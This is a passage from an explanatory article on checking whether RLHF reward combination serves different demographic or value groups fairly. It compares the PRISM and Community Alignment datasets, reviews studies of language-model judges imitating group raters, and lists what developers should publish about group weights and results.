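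The most direct evidence comes from having members of each group rate actual responses, but collecting enough ratings is expensive. If a group's true win rate is near 50 per cent, 50 independent judgments give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 400 reduce it to 2.5. The judgments should also come from many people, since 400 from two members would mostly reflect their tastes.

### Datasets that record who gave each rating

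Two large public datasets link each rating to the person who gave it, so they can support tests by group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then rated responses on a slider scored from 1 to 100.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, which covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compare it with PRISM and with HH, an older dataset from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness:

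| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links ratings to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| People in demographically balanced subsets | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

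PRISM is better for studying a wide range of backgrounds, and Community Alignment is better for comparing groups on the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample skews White, Western and educated, and that all participants speak English. They also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so the data are of little use for studying preferences over long answers. PRISM's slider records how strongly someone feels, but the researchers warn that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Community Alignment covers only five countries. Its annotators were paid workers on a data-labelling platform, and balancing them by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't make them representative in other ways.

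Both datasets also depend on which responses people could choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that the English responses of 21 models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. When a model independently produced four responses to a prompt, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized economic and physical security. A group that wanted such a response could not have shown this by choosing from those sets.

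To remedy this, they asked one model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. Fine-tuning on comparisons of these responses steered models towards a chosen value in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of tests, while fine-tuning on comparisons of ordinary samples did little better than chance. Community Alignment uses this method for each conversation's opening responses. Tests of a combined policy need the same precaution, because a group's losses will look small if all the responses being compared fail to meet its preferences in the same way.

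### How well model judges stand in for group members

A cheaper option is to tell a language model to judge responses as a member of a group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by having 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive real texts were. They compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of the group it was imitating, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible difference.

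When given no description of the rater, instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Telling these models to answer as a Black person made them match Black annotators less well, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. For Black women, the loss on offensiveness was 0.087. The average effect across all groups was close to zero because improvements for some groups, including White annotators and men, offset the losses.

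The models seemed to exaggerate how groups' ratings differ from the average. Black annotators rated texts as more offensive than the overall average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised theirs by 0.039. Larger models were no easier to steer towards a group. Models without instruction tuning didn't show this pattern, and adding a description of the group improved their match with every group. The study covered only English texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters, with about six ratings per text, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current judges.

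Imitating a specific person is also difficult. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or neither. Without information about the annotator, a model correctly predicted 45 per cent of harmlessness judgments and 50 per cent of helpfulness judgments. The recommended setup, which added eight of the person's earlier judgments and their spoken explanations, reached 58 and 56 per cent. Averaged over all the setups, the method was not clearly better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. When someone disagreed with the majority, it predicted their answer only 36 to 37 per cent of the time, barely above the 33 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy matters most for these people in a test of how minorities are treated. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

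Other results look much better. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90 per cent of cases, but the annotators were nine computer science graduate students, who made 419 individual judgments about which response suited somebody else's profile. Zhang and colleagues' judge, based on GPT-4o, correctly identified which response better expressed a stated value 78 to 91 per cent of the time.

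These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Recognizing that a response is more traditional, or fits a written profile, requires reading the text correctly, while predicting whether members of a group would prefer it requires knowing those people. A developer can reasonably use a model judge for the first task, but should check its predictions against real members' preferences before using it for the second. The developer has to check each group separately, since a high overall agreement rate could hide poor agreement with a minority.

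Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to check. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) describe grouping judgments by the reasons people give, by an established list of human values, or by demographic traits, which they treat as stand-ins for values. They test whether a model's predictions are calibrated for each group. When the model predicts a 70 per cent chance of some judgment, for example, about 70 per cent of the group's judgments should agree. Repeating the test with more than one grouping can reveal losses among people who share values but no demographic label.

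### What developers should publish

According to Coyne, technical reports often leave the reasons for RLHF design choices "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, mentioned the relative weighting of its reward signals but not the weights. A developer who combines group rewards should publish at least:

- **The groups:** how the developer defined them, each one's share of the population and of the training data, and how many people supplied its comparisons.
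- **The normalization:** the formula, and whether the developer applied it to each prompt separately or to the whole dataset.
- **The weights or welfare rule:** the exact values, any adjustments during training and the size of the KL penalty.
- **The reason for them:** whether the annotators represent the public, provide evidence or apply the developer's own standards, and why that role supports these weights.
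- **The results by group:** each group's gap before and after training, its members' own ratings with margins of error, and the outcome of the four sensitivity tests.

For the worked conflict, the developer would have to report that equal weights reduced A's gap from 0.83 to 0.24 and raised B's from 0.09 to 0.41. The developer would also have to report that B's preferred response would win if A's weight were below 0.22. Members of B could then dispute the reason for the weights instead of guessing why the model seldom gives them what they want.

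Outside reviewers who can't see the reward functions can't run the sensitivity tests, but they can recruit members of each group to compare the new model with its predecessor. If one group consistently prefers the old model, the developer needs to explain why the new one serves that group worse, regardless of how the rewards were weighted.
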